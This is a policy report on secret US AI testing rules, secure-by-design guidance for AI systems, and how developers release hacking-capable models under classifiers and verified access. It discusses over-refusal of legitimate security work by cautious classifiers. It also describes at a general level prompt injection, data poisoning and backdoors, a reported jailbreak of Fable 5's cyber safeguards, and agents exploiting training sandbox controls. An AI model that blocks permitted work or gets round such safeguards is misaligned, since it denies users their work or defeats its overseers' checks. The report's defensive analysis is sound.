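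The framework reportedly excludes open models. This is a large gap, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so reviewing closed models gives defenders a head start but not lasting protection.

It is also unclear which companies are taking part. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

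Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The White House science office then released 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found. It had to list them, though, and this table summarises the list as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

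| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection of internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and commercial confidentiality |

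The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. It said it withheld the messages because it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose some of their own customers and the government approves them.

The national security justification fits poorly with what an unnamed White House official said in August. The official implied that the framework was unclassified and said this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it. Protect Democracy also points out that the order requires only the benchmark to be classified.

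The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown about it. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the latest refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The White House had apparently still not published the framework by early December.

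### Early warning or licensing in practice

People who favour voluntary testing argue that it warns the government without giving it the power to block a release. In June an American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time. Even so, an agency that learns of such flaws a month before a model's release can start repairing them.

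The James Madison Institute supports a version of government testing in which developers share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. It notes that this requires no new law, and warns that any administration could use a compulsory checkpoint as a political tool.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States already has such a checkpoint because the government now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. It also argues that the directive against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 was voluntary in name only.

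Critics are right that developers now have good reason to fear refusing a government review, but the evidence does not show that the administration punished Anthropic for refusing one. A jailbreak reportedly triggered the administration's action against the company, and relations between the two were already bad. A developer's refusal to take part in the framework would be the best test of whether it is voluntary, but no refusal is publicly known.

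The law offers developers limited protection. A compulsory permit system would need authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly block a system without plausible legal backing, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. But the administration has already used an existing statute, export-control law, to make a model unavailable for more than two weeks, so a developer might win a lawsuit only after its launch had suffered.

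The present arrangement may be worse for developers than a licence in one respect, because a well-designed licensing law would give them published standards, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress does not oppose government power over dangerous models, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

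### What needs to be secret

The case for a secret benchmark is fairly strong. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that adversaries who could read the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also keeps the solutions out of training data. A columnist in Semafor's *View* adds that early access mainly gives the government a head start in cyber defence and attack, which it would want to keep private anyway.

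The NSA's role is contentious because the agency both protects government systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a newly discovered vulnerability is useful for either task. Hickok objects to letting an intelligence agency judge the models and help choose who gets them early. She notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role.

Keeping the tests secret does not require keeping secret the rules for deciding which models to review. American export controls on encryption and computer hardware have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy (2026) proposes the same division for AI in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. A developer could then tell from a public measure of computing power or capability whether to expect a review, without seeing the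 tests. The EU already publishes its criteria, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

A public threshold would be cruder for AI than for encryption. Key length is easy to measure and closely related to a key's strength, whereas training computation is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack. The threshold could still serve as a first filter, with the classified benchmark used to decide difficult cases.

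Keeping the framework secret probably also helps the largest developers. The National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Only a few people had seen the final version by September, Semafor reported. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around them, while a smaller rival may not know whether its next model will need a review.

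The disadvantage may be modest for now, since companies with less advanced models are likely to fall outside the framework, but it would grow as those companies caught up. The Next Web reported that a politically mixed coalition asked the government in September to publish how it reviews models. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had already called the secrecy "baffling".

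### Choosing the trusted partners

Early access to a model lets a bank or software company find its own security flaws before attackers get the same tool, and may also give it an advantage over competitors. Yet the law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one political party before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without published criteria or partners' names.

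The government's concern about confidential customer lists is a much stronger reason to withhold names than to withhold the criteria, which need not identify anyone.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed two changes that wouldn't require declassifying the benchmark. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. The first change would have the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

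The second change is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, and one might be that it runs a power grid or maintains software that many hospitals use. An organisation could then judge whether it qualified and challenge a refusal that seemed inconsistent.

The proposal for partners looks easier to carry out and would directly answer the complaint about arbitrary choice. The proposed assessors would be independent of AI developers but less independent of the government, because many of them work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical mistakes in the benchmark but would find it hard to resist political pressure from their sponsor. They would also add time to a review limited to 30 days, unless they did most of their work on the benchmark before a model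 arrived.

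## Building security in during design and training

By the time a model is tested before release, its developer has already chosen the training data, built on third-party software and decided which systems the model can reach. A tester who finds a weakness in one of those choices may have no good way to remove it. Official guidance on AI security therefore starts with the first design decisions. It deals mainly with protecting AI systems from attackers, although some of the measures, such as limits on access, also make misuse harder.

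### Secure by design in ordinary software

Software makers have often shipped products quickly and fixed flaws as people found them. Their customers had to install the patches, change unsafe settings and pay for the break-ins. Secure by design means making security a requirement from the first design decision, with the maker responsible for it instead of the customer. Secure by default means shipping a product with its safest settings already on.

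Suppose a maker sells a remote-access server to 10,000 firms with multi-factor authentication switched off, and a fifth of them never find the setting. An attacker who steals a password from any of those 2,000 firms can get in. The maker could have protected nearly all of them by switching the setting on by default before the first sale.

CISA, the NCSC and other agencies set out the secure by design approach for software makers in 2023. That November, they applied it to AI in NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The agencies acknowledged that the approach takes significant resources throughout a product's life, but argued that it prevents costly redesigns later. They gave no figure for the saving. Britain takes the same approach to internet-connected devices and app stores, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government response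 to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

### Why late fixes work less well for AI

Late fixes to ordinary software work fairly well. A programmer who learns that a login page skips the password check can find the faulty lines, correct them and send customers a patch. A model has no such lines to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that the developer adjusted together in training.

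Suppose an attacker has used a few hundred poisoned files to teach a coding model to write insecure code. Deleting the files afterwards does not change the weights. The developer can train the model further to suppress the behaviour, but some backdoors survive this. The surest remedy is to retrain from a copy saved before the poisoning. But the developer has to notice the problem first, and according to DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), that will probably happen only after training, if at all.

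Prompt injection is hard to patch because the model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from the attacker's, so there is no single faulty check to repair. Developers can train the model to ignore suspicious instructions and add filters around it. These measures make attacks fail more often, but an attacker can keep rephrasing. Restricting what the system is able to do can limit the damage more dependably. For example, an email assistant that can draft replies but has no means of sending them cannot forward a user's contracts to an attacker, whatever instructions it reads.

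Withdrawing access is technically easy but often hard in practice. If a company launches an assistant that works through an administrator's account, its customers will build their routines around what that account can do. Restricting the account's permissions later breaks those routines, and some customers will refuse the change. Ordinary software has the same problem, but an AI agent can also use broad access in ways that nobody specified when granting it.

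The strength of the argument depends on the system. A firm that adapts a small model can retrain it in an afternoon, whereas the developer of a frontier model may have spent months on training. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to have contingency plans for when they cannot provide an update.

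DSIT acknowledges in its Code that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk whatever controls people apply. This is a reason to limit, at the design stage, what the system could do if an attacker gained control of the model.

### The Guidelines of November 2023

Organisations from 18 countries, including Israel, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, issued the Guidelines. Seventeen companies and research groups contributed, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their engineers knew the systems best, but contributing also gave the companies a say in how demanding the advice would be.

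The NCSC and CISA guidance covers much more than frontier models. It applies to any system that uses machine learning, such as a chatbot or a bank's fraud detector, but not to programs that follow hand-written rules. It is mainly for providers that run a model on an organisation's own computers or reach one over the internet through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Many of these providers have never trained a large model.

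The Guidelines take three priorities from secure by design:

- **Ownership.** The provider takes responsibility for its customers' security.
- **Openness.** It practises "radical transparency and accountability".
- **Leadership.** It organises itself so that security is a top business priority.

The first priority matters most in AI because products have long supply chains. A clinic might buy an appointment assistant from a small firm that rents a model from a large one, and neither the clinic nor the small firm can see how the model was built. The agencies therefore want component suppliers to protect users further down the chain. If a supplier cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

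The advice covers four stages: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. Most items describe what a well-run organisation does, and none is compulsory.

### Secure design

The first item is staff awareness. Senior leaders should understand the threats, developers should learn secure coding, and users should receive guidance on risks specific to AI. Otherwise, a manager might approve giving a chatbot access to customer files without realising that it could follow instructions in a stranger's text.

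Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how they could do it and what would follow. The agencies want providers to consider the effects on users and society as well as on themselves, and to record their decisions. They also want providers to expect threats to grow as AI systems become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

*Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos wrote for the British government's DSIT, sets out a scenario in which a local council builds a chatbot to handle planning applications. A threat model for the chatbot might include an applicant who hides instructions in an uploaded plan to extract a neighbour's personal details. The council could respond by letting the chatbot open only the logged-in user's file.

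The design should then treat security as equal to function and performance. The provider starts by asking whether the task needs AI at all. If it does, NCSC and CISA recommend a number of measures, including these:

- Scan and isolate any model from outside before using it. Some model files can run commands on the computer that opens them, so a provider should treat them as untrusted code.
- Restrict the actions that the AI can trigger, with a separate fail-safe if necessary.
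- Make users log in and confirm before they send sensitive information to an outside service.
- Leave riskier features off until the user chooses to turn them on.

The choice of model affects security. A larger model usually needs more training data, which gives an attacker more places to tamper, and its behavior is harder to explain. The agencies suggest that a simpler, more transparent model may sometimes be better. That advice is easier for the council to follow than for a frontier developer, whose customers are paying for the most capable model. The agencies also mention adversarial training, in which developers add examples of attacks to the training data so that the model learns to resist them.

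### Secure development

A provider should hold its suppliers of models, data and software to the standards it applies to its own work, and have an alternative ready if a critical supplier does not meet them. For the council, that might mean continuing to take planning applications on paper or by telephone.

Next, the provider needs to identify its assets, which include the model, data and software, as well as prompts, logs and test reports. Logs are easy to overlook, but they may contain everything users typed. An assessment of a model's weaknesses would also help an attacker. The provider should also be able to restore a version it knows to be good.

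Documentation should record where training data came from, what the system is for, its limits and safeguards, how it might fail, and how long the provider will keep the data. It should also include cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. Even a tiny change to a file produces a different hash, so anyone who downloads a model can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the file has not changed since the developer calculated the hash, but not that it was safe to begin with.

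NCSC and CISA want AI providers to keep track of technical debt from the start. Technical debt is the later work created by shortcuts that engineers take to finish sooner. The agencies accept that some debt is normal, and they expect AI projects to have a lot of it because development is fast and there are few common standards.

### From advice to requirements in the British Code

DSIT's Code, published on 31 January 2025, has 13 principles and builds on the 2023 Guidelines. It assigns most principles to particular groups: developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who put it to use; and data custodians, who control the data. One company may be all three. The Code also adds a fifth stage, end of life, which covers disposing of models and data or transferring them to someone else. It does not cover academics who build systems only for research and have no plan to deploy them.

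The biggest change from the Guidelines is in the Code's verbs, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The whole Code is voluntary, so a "shall" binds only organisations that want to say they follow it. This table gives some of the provisions on design, development and testing.

| Subject | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Review the threat model regularly and cover attacks specific to AI |
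| Human oversight | If oversight is one of the safeguards, build and check technical measures to support it | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| Recovery | Adapt disaster plans to attacks on AI | Be able to restore a known good version |
| Public training data | Record its source, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Include the web address and the date and time of collection |
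| Prompts | Keep an audit trail for models, data and prompts | Log changes to the standing instructions that guide the model |
| Testing | Test the security of everything before release | Use independent testers |

Several requirements have no weaker alternative. Developers must release hashes for any model components they pass on, and limit the AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. They must also manage the risk from functions the product doesn't use, such as image processing in a model used only to read text.

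The Code's division between requirements and recommendations is sometimes odd. Being able to restore a good version is only a recommendation, although it is one of the few dependable remedies for poisoning. DSIT wrote in its consultation reply that it had made continuous monitoring of a system's infrastructure a requirement, but the published Code still words it as a recommendation, using "should".

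### The European standard

The British government wrote the Code partly as a draft for a wider standard. It took the text to ETSI, one of three official European standards bodies, which issued a technical specification in April 2025. The specification has 72 items under 13 principles, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI adopted a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

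The ETSI standard's wording is nearly identical to the British Code's. ETSI added links to the EU AI Act, noting that the standard's "developers" can be "providers" under the Act and its "system operators" can be "deployers". The standard remains voluntary, but companies can now require the same standard in contracts across Europe. In January, ETSI (2026) also announced a report applying the standard to generative AI and covering matters well beyond cybersecurity, such as deepfakes and copyright.

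DSIT promised to update the Code to match the European standard based on it, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) said in January that this would happen soon. In May the government's page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still offered the original version. The two texts are so similar that the delay makes little practical difference to a firm choosing between them.

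### American guidance on development and data

NIST instead extended its existing Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices for any software maker. In July 2024 it published an add-on for AI, SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues. The add-on is for companies that make models, companies that build products on them, and organisations that buy those products. NIST intends readers to use it with version 1.1 of the main framework.

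This arrangement suits a company that already follows the framework, since its engineers can add AI tasks to a process they know. A company new to the framework has to read both documents. One added task is to check the integrity of data before using it for training, testing or fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose). Both the framework and the add-on are advice. President Biden's executive order on AI called for the add-on, which stayed in place after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

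In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, together with the British, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies, published guidance specifically on training data. It covers poisoning, untrustworthy suppliers and data drift, in which the data a system processes in use gradually diverges from its training data. Drift can occur without an attacker, but it can look like an attack, and attackers can disguise their activity as drift.

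The guidance recommends tracking where data came from, encrypting it, limiting who can change it, and using hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. Hashes are particularly useful for data from the web, because a large dataset may be only a list of web addresses whose contents each developer downloads separately. If a site's domain registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and put poisoned content there before the next developer downloads it. A hash of the original content would reveal the change, but it would not help if the content was already poisoned when the list was compiled.

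### Agents that write software

AI agents now write a good deal of software, which is a problem for guidance that assumes human programmers. Villa, a lawyer at Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, argues in *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* that NIST's Secure Software Development Framework depends on tools that behave the same way each time, amounts of code that people can review, and programmers who can learn secure habits. Given the same request, an agent may write safe code one day and unsafe code the next, and it can produce more code in an afternoon than a team can read.

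Villa wants NIST to require code review and testing for all AI-written code, done by a separate tool rather than the model that wrote it. Sonar has an obvious interest in this requirement. It reports about 1,200 security issues per million lines from unchecked models but gives no comparable figure for human programmers. The case for a separate check doesn't depend on that figure, because a model that misunderstood a security rule while writing code may well misunderstand it again while reviewing.

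Outside evidence suggests that AI-written code is a real source of vulnerabilities, though the size of the problem is uncertain. Researchers at Georgia Tech traced at least 35 vulnerabilities disclosed in March 2026 directly to AI-written code, up from 15 in February and six in January, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks*. Some of the increase may come from wider use of AI or better tracing.

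NIST's draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) proposed new and improved practices and was open for comment from 17 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. The agenda for NIST's January *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) included an AI profile for the framework. NIST also began publishing a continually updated demonstration of how to follow the framework with commercial tools, described in *New Live Guidelines for Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations Practices*.

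When NIST asked for advice on AI agents in early 2026, the most common request was to extend existing documents, including SP 800-218A, rather than write new ones. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown's CSET among those who made this request. Extending the documents would save work for companies that already follow them, but it may also preserve the kind of assumptions Villa criticises.

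### An invented company builds a coding assistant

Suppose Larkfield, a company with 40 employees, wants to sell an assistant that reads a customer's code, suggests changes and runs tests. It plans to fine-tune an open-weight model on public code and expects 300 customers within a year. Training costs $50,000, testing costs $20,000, and engineers cost $100 an hour. The figures are invented.

**Threats.** The team spends two days listing ways to attack the assistant. Someone could hide instructions in a file it reads, poison the public code, or steal the passwords that give it access to customers' projects. In a real case from March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust found a critical flaw in the cloud service for OpenAI's Codex coding agent that exposed login details for the code-hosting site GitHub, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The team also lists a threat specific to coding models,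 which sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it. Larkfield records each threat, the planned response and the person responsible.

In an early design, the assistant had a full account on each customer's system. Larkfield instead limits it to a temporary copy of one project, lets it install packages only from an approved list, and requires a person to accept its proposed changes. The team records every permission and the reason for it. This work takes 80 hours and costs $8,000. If Larkfield narrowed the access after release, it might need six hours with each customer to replace accounts and repair broken routines. That would total 1,800 hours, or $180,000, and customers would be exposed in the meantime.

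Larkfield compares two open-weight models for its assistant. The larger one scores slightly better and can also process images and sound, which the assistant doesn't need. The smaller one has published hashes and a clear account of its training data. The company picks the smaller model, checks the hash, opens the file on an isolated machine and repeats the published tests. It keeps the results and a page explaining the choice. Changing models after release would mean paying for fine-tuning and testing again, and customers would have to check that the assistant still worked for them.

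**Data.** Larkfield collects two million files from 5,000 public projects. For each file it saves the address, the time of collection and a hash, and removes any passwords it finds. The records cost $6,000. Six months after release, researchers report that attackers tampered with 40 of those projects during one week in March. Larkfield checks its records and finds that it copied 12 of them that week. It removes the affected files and repeats the training and testing for $70,000. Without the records, it wouldn't know whether it had used the altered files and would have to collect and check everything again, for a total of $200,000.

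**Training.** Larkfield trains the model in a separate environment that only four employees can enter, and saves and hashes a copy of the model at regular intervals. If the poisoned files had come in only during the last 40% of training, the company could restart from a clean copy for $20,000 instead of $50,000. The model runs commands during part of its training, so Larkfield also follows the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026. According to National Law Review, these include assessing the risks before training begins, using computers that the company discards afterwards, and allowing connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls. Larkfield's chief executive signs the risk assessment before training starts.

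**Debt and disclosure.** To launch on time, the team stores all customers' logs together. It records this as technical debt and sets a date for separating them, because each new customer will make the job harder. It also tells customers that the assistant cannot reliably ignore instructions hidden in code. The British Code requires developers to tell the organisations that use their systems about unresolved threats like this one. The warning gives customers a reason to keep secrets out of the projects they share.

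A simple calculation shows when a precaution pays for itself. If it costs c and saves s when a particular problem occurs, it is worthwhile when the probability of the problem is greater than:

break-even probability = c / s

The data records cost $6,000 and save $130,000 if somebody reports poisoning, so they pay for themselves if the chance of a report is above about 4.6%. Larkfield may estimate a lower chance, in which case a company considering only its own costs would skip the records.

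But customers also lose money while they use a poisoned model. If the records let Larkfield replace the model sooner and save its customers a total of $500,000, the break-even probability falls to just under 1%. Developers pay for the precaution but others receive most of the benefit, so developers have too little reason to take it. This is a large part of the case for making them responsible for their customers' security.

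### Complaints about vagueness and cost

The British consultation, held from May to August 2024, drew 123 responses. Of the 116 that addressed the overall plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 80% supported it. Each of the 12 principles then in the draft had at least 83% support. The respondents chose to take part, and many were trade bodies, so these figures are weak evidence of what the average firm thinks.

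Opinion was much more divided on whether the draft was detailed enough to improve security. Of 107 respondents, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT described the 45% as a majority, but it is a majority only of those who answered yes or no. Even among those who said yes and explained why, the most common comment was that the Code needed more detail or guidance.

DSIT responded by commissioning the implementation guide and keeping the Code short, because it did not want to be prescriptive. Some of its changes made compliance with the Code harder to check. It removed specific time periods from the training requirements. It also cut back detailed testing provisions after respondents objected that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Sotiropoulos defines "regularly" in the guide as anything from continuously to once a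 year, depending on the risk.

An auditor can check some provisions in minutes, such as whether a developer has published hashes or kept a list of data sources. But the Code also requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", without stating which attacks they must withstand or how often. No developer of a language model can fully meet that requirement today, because prompt injection has no complete remedy. After a week of testing, a company and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether the company complies.

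The implementation guide deliberately leaves it to standards bodies to set out how to verify that an organisation has met each provision. According to techUK, ETSI was still developing a companion document for this purpose, TS 104 216, in January 2026. Until customers have an agreed method of checking, a careful supplier will find it hard to prove that it is safer than a careless one.

Of the 65 organisations that answered, 62% said the Code would have financial implications for them and 15% said it would not. They mentioned staff time and a shortage of people with the right skills, but hardly any gave figures. DSIT replied, also without giving figures, that it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security. Its claim is plausible for a bank but less certain for a five-person firm, which would have to pay for the precautions even though it may never suffer an attack.

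The guide takes small organisations into account. Its scenarios include a small shop with a sales chatbot, a law firm that combines an open model with confidential casework, and a rural organisation that advises farmers on pests. A firm that only rents a model through an API can skip much of the work on training data. ETSI's standards are also free. The cheapest measures are among the most useful for such a firm: giving the chatbot little access, keeping a list of what it uses, and asking the supplier which threats remain unresolved. Independent testing is much harder to afford, which may be a good reason for the Code to recommend rather than require it.

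Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once, while others agreed with DSIT that regulation would burden smaller companies. DSIT kept the Code voluntary and put its effort into the European standard. Both views have merit because the Code covers both a shop's chatbot and a frontier model. A law could apply the requirements only to large developers or to systems that could do serious harm.

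## Security at release and in use, including for AI agents

A well-built model can still cause harm if its developer runs it on poorly protected computers, gives it to the wrong people or fails to notice misuse. The deployment and operation stages of the 2023 Guidelines cover these problems for AI systems in general. Developers have since worked out their own ways to release models that are good at hacking, and in 2026 the Five Eyes agencies published separate advice on AI agents.

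### Running a system under the 2023 Guidelines

NCSC and CISA want providers to control access to the model, its data and the API through which customers use it, and to separate the environments that hold sensitive code or data. These controls should start during research, because an attacker can steal or alter a model long before its release.

A provider should release a system only after effective security testing, such as benchmarks and red teaming, and should tell users about the system's known limits. The agencies do not define a passing result, so each provider decides whether its results are good enough.

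Ideally, the provider offers only the most secure setting. Where customers need options, the default should protect them against common threats. For example, an assistant that searches a firm's files could start with access to a single folder, and an administrator would have to add any others. The provider should also tell customers which parts of security they are responsible for.

Once the system is in use, the provider should log what people ask it and watch for sudden or gradual changes in its output. A gradual change may be harmless data drift or a sign that someone has tampered with the system. The agencies treat security incidents as inevitable, so they ask providers to prepare response plans, train the staff who will carry them out and keep offline backups. Providers should also give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. Otherwise, a small firm that declined to pay for logs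 might be unable to tell what an attacker took.

Automatic updates fix vulnerabilities quickly, and the agencies want every product to include them by default. But a small change to a model, its data or its standing instructions can change how the whole system behaves, and a customer's own safeguards may suddenly stop working. The agencies therefore want providers to test major changes as thoroughly as a new version. Providers should also let customers try a new model early, or stay on the old version while they check the new one.

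Providers should share what they learn from attacks and give security researchers permission to look for vulnerabilities and report them. Anthropic, for instance, invites researchers to report ways to bypass the cyber safeguards on its Fable 5 model, and has drafted a five-level scale for rating their severity.

### Four ways to release a model that is good at hacking

The Guidelines ask providers to prevent malicious use, but give little help with a model whose ordinary programming skill is also useful for attacks. A developer has four main options:

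- Full release: anyone can use the model, with no special limits on cyber work. This makes sense if the model adds little to the tools attackers already have.
- Release with refusals and monitoring: anyone can use the model, but the developer blocks risky requests and looks for signs of misuse.
- Verified access: people who prove who they are and what they do get a version that refuses less.
- No release: the developer keeps the model to itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time for safety work.

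Anthropic restricted access tightly at first. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had no plans to release the model to the public. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. For example, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The maintainers could fix the flaw before attackers had a similar model.

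In June Anthropic opened the project to 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for dangerous uses of Fable 5. When they flag a high-risk request about hacking or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead in most cases, Fortune (2026) reported. Organisations in the restricted programme could upgrade to Mythos 5, a closely related version with some of the safeguards lifted.

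Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. They also block "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and writing exploits, until Anthropic can better limit this work to people it trusts. They allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning public systems, but block a large fraction. Benign work, such as debugging and installing patches, should go through.

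Finding vulnerabilities can be high-risk or low-risk. Fable 5 is allowed to look for flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not for flaws that usually take a top expert to find. This boundary will move as other models improve.

### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI started with a public model and loosened its restrictions for people it had vetted. The pilot began in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker, the company considers who is asking as well as what they ask.

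In April the programme grew to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI may limit access for customers whose data it does not keep, because it cannot see what they do with the model.

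Anthropic reorganised its own scheme into three tiers in October. The details in this table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
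| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The US government helps review every application for the top tier. Extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage remain forbidden in all three tiers.

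A developer can also give defenders a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 since August to scan their own code and suggest patches. They cannot give it other instructions, such as to write an exploit, and a person must approve each patch. This looks like a good compromise for a company that only wants to fix its software. The arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own, because a list of flaws in somebody else's program would help an attacker.

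### What the limits cost legitimate researchers

Most of the people a cautious filter blocks are honest, because honest people send nearly all the requests. Suppose a developer receives a million cyber requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 10% of the legitimate ones misses 50 malicious requests and blocks 99,900 legitimate ones. A stricter filter that blocks 99% and 20% misses only 10, but blocks 199,800 legitimate requests. It stops 40 more malicious requests a day at the price of 99,900 more interruptions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those 40 requests could do. (The numbers are invented.)

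Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, acknowledged that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

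Anthropic said Opus 4.8 took over in under 5% of sessions on average, CMOtech UK reported. That average includes people who never ask about security, so full-time security researchers probably run into the limits much more often. In September the company relaxed the safeguards after developers complained, and some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Neither figure measures how many vulnerabilities went unfixed because of the interruptions.

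The dispute over the US directive in June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, shows how hard it is to block only attackers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the company had found a way to make Fable 5 write proofs of concept, which are small programs that demonstrate a vulnerability. Attackers can build on these programs, but defenders use them to understand flaws and check that patches work. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who saw a copy of Amazon's findings, argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

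Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed in a single version of Firefox, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. This is good evidence that such models help defenders, but it doesn't show how much defensive work stopped during the shutdown.

Verified access reduces the interruptions but adds paperwork. Individuals can't apply for the tier that permits exploit development, although independent researchers find many vulnerabilities. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. These rules keep out some impostors but also favour established companies.

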